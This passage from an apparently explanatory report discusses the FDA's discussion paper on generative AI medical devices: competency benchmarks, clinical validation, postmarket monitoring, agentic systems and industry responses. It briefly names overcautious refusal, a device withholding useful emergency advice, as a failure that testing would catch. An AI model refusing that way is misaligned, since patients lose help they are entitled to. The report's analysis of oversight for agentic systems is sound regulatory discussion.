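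Innolitics also describes UpDoc's language-model product, cleared by the FDA on 23 December 2025, as a narrow function under clinician supervision. The model handles the conversation, and a fixed protocol governs the rest. Yet MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may differ over whether using a language model only for conversation makes the whole product a generative AI device.

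### What the FDA has left open

The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not change policy or set expectations for the evidence in future applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to carry out these ideas or would need new powers from Congress. Lenz thinks the suggestions for premarket review fit existing processes but those for monitoring after sale may require new authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts also question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

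The grid does not determine which software is a device. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI now used in health care may fall outside its device oversight, but does not say which. The agency also has not linked the grid to the three device classes or said how much evidence it would want for each part of the grid. A company could confidently place its product on the grid and still not know whether it needs a 510(k), a De Novo request or no submission.

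The FDA's policy on decision support also stays the same. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency sees a connection between the proposal and Criterion 4, since in both cases it considers whether users know enough to evaluate an output. But the two can treat the same product very differently. Under Criterion 4, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can be exempt from device law if an oncologist can review the reasons for its ranking, even though a wrong ranking could do severe harm.

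Covington warns that formal policy could take several months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but its main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. It accepted the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress wrote them into law. The first few generative AI devices could set precedents in the same way.

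### Testing software like a trainee doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency" assessment for generative AI that resembles how doctors are assessed. Examiners test doctors on a range of knowledge and skills, since they cannot test every case a doctor might meet, and the doctors then work under supervision. Similarly, a company would first benchmark its device and then confirm that it works in clinical conditions. The company would have to test the finished product, including its prompts, search tools and safeguards, not only the underlying model.

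Benchmarking means running the device through standard tests without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements:

- The three safety elements cover recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task and admitting uncertainty.
- The four elements of clinical proficiency cover medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations and communication.
- Two elements cover whether performance holds up when testers repeat or rephrase a question, and across different groups of patients.
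- The last element applies only to agentic systems, which can plan and carry out several steps by themselves.

Companies would use only the elements relevant to their product and its risks.

Some of these tests target mistakes that clinicians may not notice. For example, the FDA would test a device on contraindications and patients with special needs, so a good test might expose the nitrofurantoin mistake in late pregnancy. A device could also fail by refusing too much, such as by withholding useful emergency advice. The communication tests would cover automation bias, although a test without real users can show only whether the output seems likely to encourage it.

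The FDA acknowledges that a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training, so a high score could partly reflect memorised answers. One of the agency's ideas is for independent organisations to keep test sets secret.

Clinical confirmation could take five forms. The least demanding is a test on past patients' data. Another is a shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a working clinic without affecting care, as Epic's second sepsis model did at Mass General Brigham. A company could also test its device on actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or run a prospective study, such as a randomised trial. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

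Digital Health Insights asks how accurate a device must be to count as "good enough". The FDA mentions two possible standards for open-ended answers: a clinician panel's consensus and a median clinician's performance. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be delayed or absent. The choice of standard could decide whether a product passes. For example, IDx-DR misses about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease, which looks poor compared with an expert examination but good for patients who would otherwise not be examined.

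The FDA also suggests that, for some products, it may be right to test the clinician and the software together. For supervised software, this would be more informative than testing the software alone because it would show how many of the software's mistakes the clinician misses. The test would need to include enough wrong outputs to measure this, and the FDA has not decided how large such studies should be.

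Lenz is unsure that the new terms help, because device makers already do much the same work under the names verification and validation. Lenz also thinks the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a company should specify what a device is supposed to do when its outputs vary so much. Without a clear specification, it is hard to set a fair pass mark.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

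The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after sale. Companies could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after major changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance as patients, data or the underlying model change.

Innolitics, a consultancy that sells this kind of work and has argued for this trade since 2024, says a premarket study tests one version on one population, months before launch. It adds that monitoring can find failures nobody predicted and spares companies a large expense before they have revenue. The argument about the limits of premarket studies is convincing for software that keeps changing, but patients bear the additional risk until someone detects a problem.

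Clinician review can take more than a month to reveal that an update has made the software less accurate. Suppose clinicians review 200 outputs a month, and an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 2% to 4%. They would expect to find four errors in a normal month and eight after the update. If the company investigates whenever they find at least eight, it will have a false alarm in about 5% of normal months, but only about a 55% chance of noticing the doubling in the first month after the update. That chance is lower if the reviewers fail to recognise some of the errors they see.

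The FDA's record gives companies little reason to count on it accepting postmarket data in place of some premarket evidence. Lenz notes that earlier guidance already allowed this, but that the agency has been reluctant to do it in practice. In April 2026, it cited the limits of monitoring when it refused to exempt some imaging software from 510(k) review. The discussion paper's proposal would at least require some testing before sale. But the FDA would have to explain why monitoring can make up for weaker evidence on generative AI, which is harder to evaluate than software that looks for one finding on a scan.

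The FDA also has not decided who would do the monitoring. It asks how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should share the work, whether other AI agents could do some of it, and how to evaluate those agents.

### Software that carries out several steps

An agentic system might read a patient's record, order a blood test, interpret the result and change a dose, using a different tool for each step. A doctor who sees only the proposed dose may not realise that the system took the patient's weight from an old entry. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time, and errors occur independently, all ten are right only about 90% of the time.

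The FDA asks whether agentic systems need additional tests or oversight because they act over several steps, use outside tools and leave people fewer chances to intervene. It has not proposed a separate framework for them, and some may not be devices. The benchmarking element for agentic systems covers whether they plan within safe limits, recognise when a tool has failed and stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

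Software seems to make better use of a clinician when it stops for approval only before irreversible actions, rather than at every step. A doctor who has to approve ten routine steps for each patient will probably stop reading them, but may carefully read one request to give a dangerous drug. The doctor would still need to see how the system arrived at that request, or an early mistake could easily go unnoticed.

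### Responses from business and medicine

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the 19 October deadline or soon after, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes as a way to think about risk and evidence. It opposes using them to decide a device's class or route to market, which existing law already governs.

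The Chamber also wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies might put similar products in different categories. It warns that sharp steps in the grid would lead manufacturers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, who would benefit from lighter requirements, but this concern is well founded. Under the FDA's earlier rule on single recommendations, developers were asking the agency how many options would be enough.

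The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it thinks the word implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather test whether a device performs specific tasks safely and identify where it does not. The FDA's ten elements already include many such tasks, so the practical difference may be small. The objection is still useful because a doctor who passes a licensing exam can usually be trusted with many things the exam did not cover, and nobody has shown that this is equally true of a language model. One flaw in a popular model could also affect thousands of patients at once.

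The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. In a separate statement, it distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. That distinction is hard to reconcile with assessing software like a trainee doctor, at least if the software would eventually work unsupervised.

The provider groups in Vaidya's report were more specific about errors and wanted developers to be held accountable for them. The AMA published its own framework at the end of October, after the comment period had closed. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the framework sets out which parties should be responsible for decisions, actions and failures involving AI in care. The AMA presented it as a call for clear accountability.

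The FDA can meet only part of this demand. It can make manufacturers prove that a device works and report problems, but when a patient sues, courts decide who pays, mostly under state law. A developer could satisfy every FDA requirement and still use its contracts to leave as much liability as possible with doctors.

### Whether companies would still want a nominal reviewer

The grid would do little to change the incentive created by the decision support exclusion. Because the grid applies only to devices, a company that offers reviewable advice to clinicians could still avoid FDA requirements altogether. As long as Congress keeps the exclusion, no grading system within device law can be less burdensome for that company than being excluded.

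Grading could make more difference to products that are devices whether or not a clinician reviews their output, such as software that drafts radiology reports or advises patients. If the required evidence increased gradually with risk, the maker of a low-risk product would save little by adding a clinician to approve its outputs, and might reasonably remove one whose approval had become a formality. For a high-risk product, moving from supervised to fully autonomous action could be expensive, so the company would have a strong reason to stop just short of full autonomy. Companies would then have the strongest incentive to keep a nominal reviewer for the products where a careless review does the most harm.

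The proposal's effect would depend largely on what the FDA accepted as supervision. If one click were enough, a reviewer in name only would qualify. The agency could prevent this by adopting something like Utah's draft definition of meaningful review, which requires that the reviewer have enough time and information to judge each case.

Testing the clinician and software together would be a more direct solution, because a company would get credit only for the mistakes its reviewers caught. If the reviewers caused more harm than they prevented, as can happen with fairly accurate software, the company would get better test results without them.

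One of the Chamber's suggestions could work against this. The Chamber wants the consequences axis to account for any human reviewer between an output and a clinical decision, including the reviewer's qualifications. But software already gets credit for supervision on the activity axis. Counting the same clinician on both axes would make a nominal reviewer more valuable to the company without making that reviewer any better at catching mistakes.

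A company might also keep a clinician reviewer to share liability, even if the FDA no longer required one. This reason for keeping a nominal reviewer would be weaker if developers were responsible for their software's errors whether or not a clinician reviewed its output, as the provider groups want.
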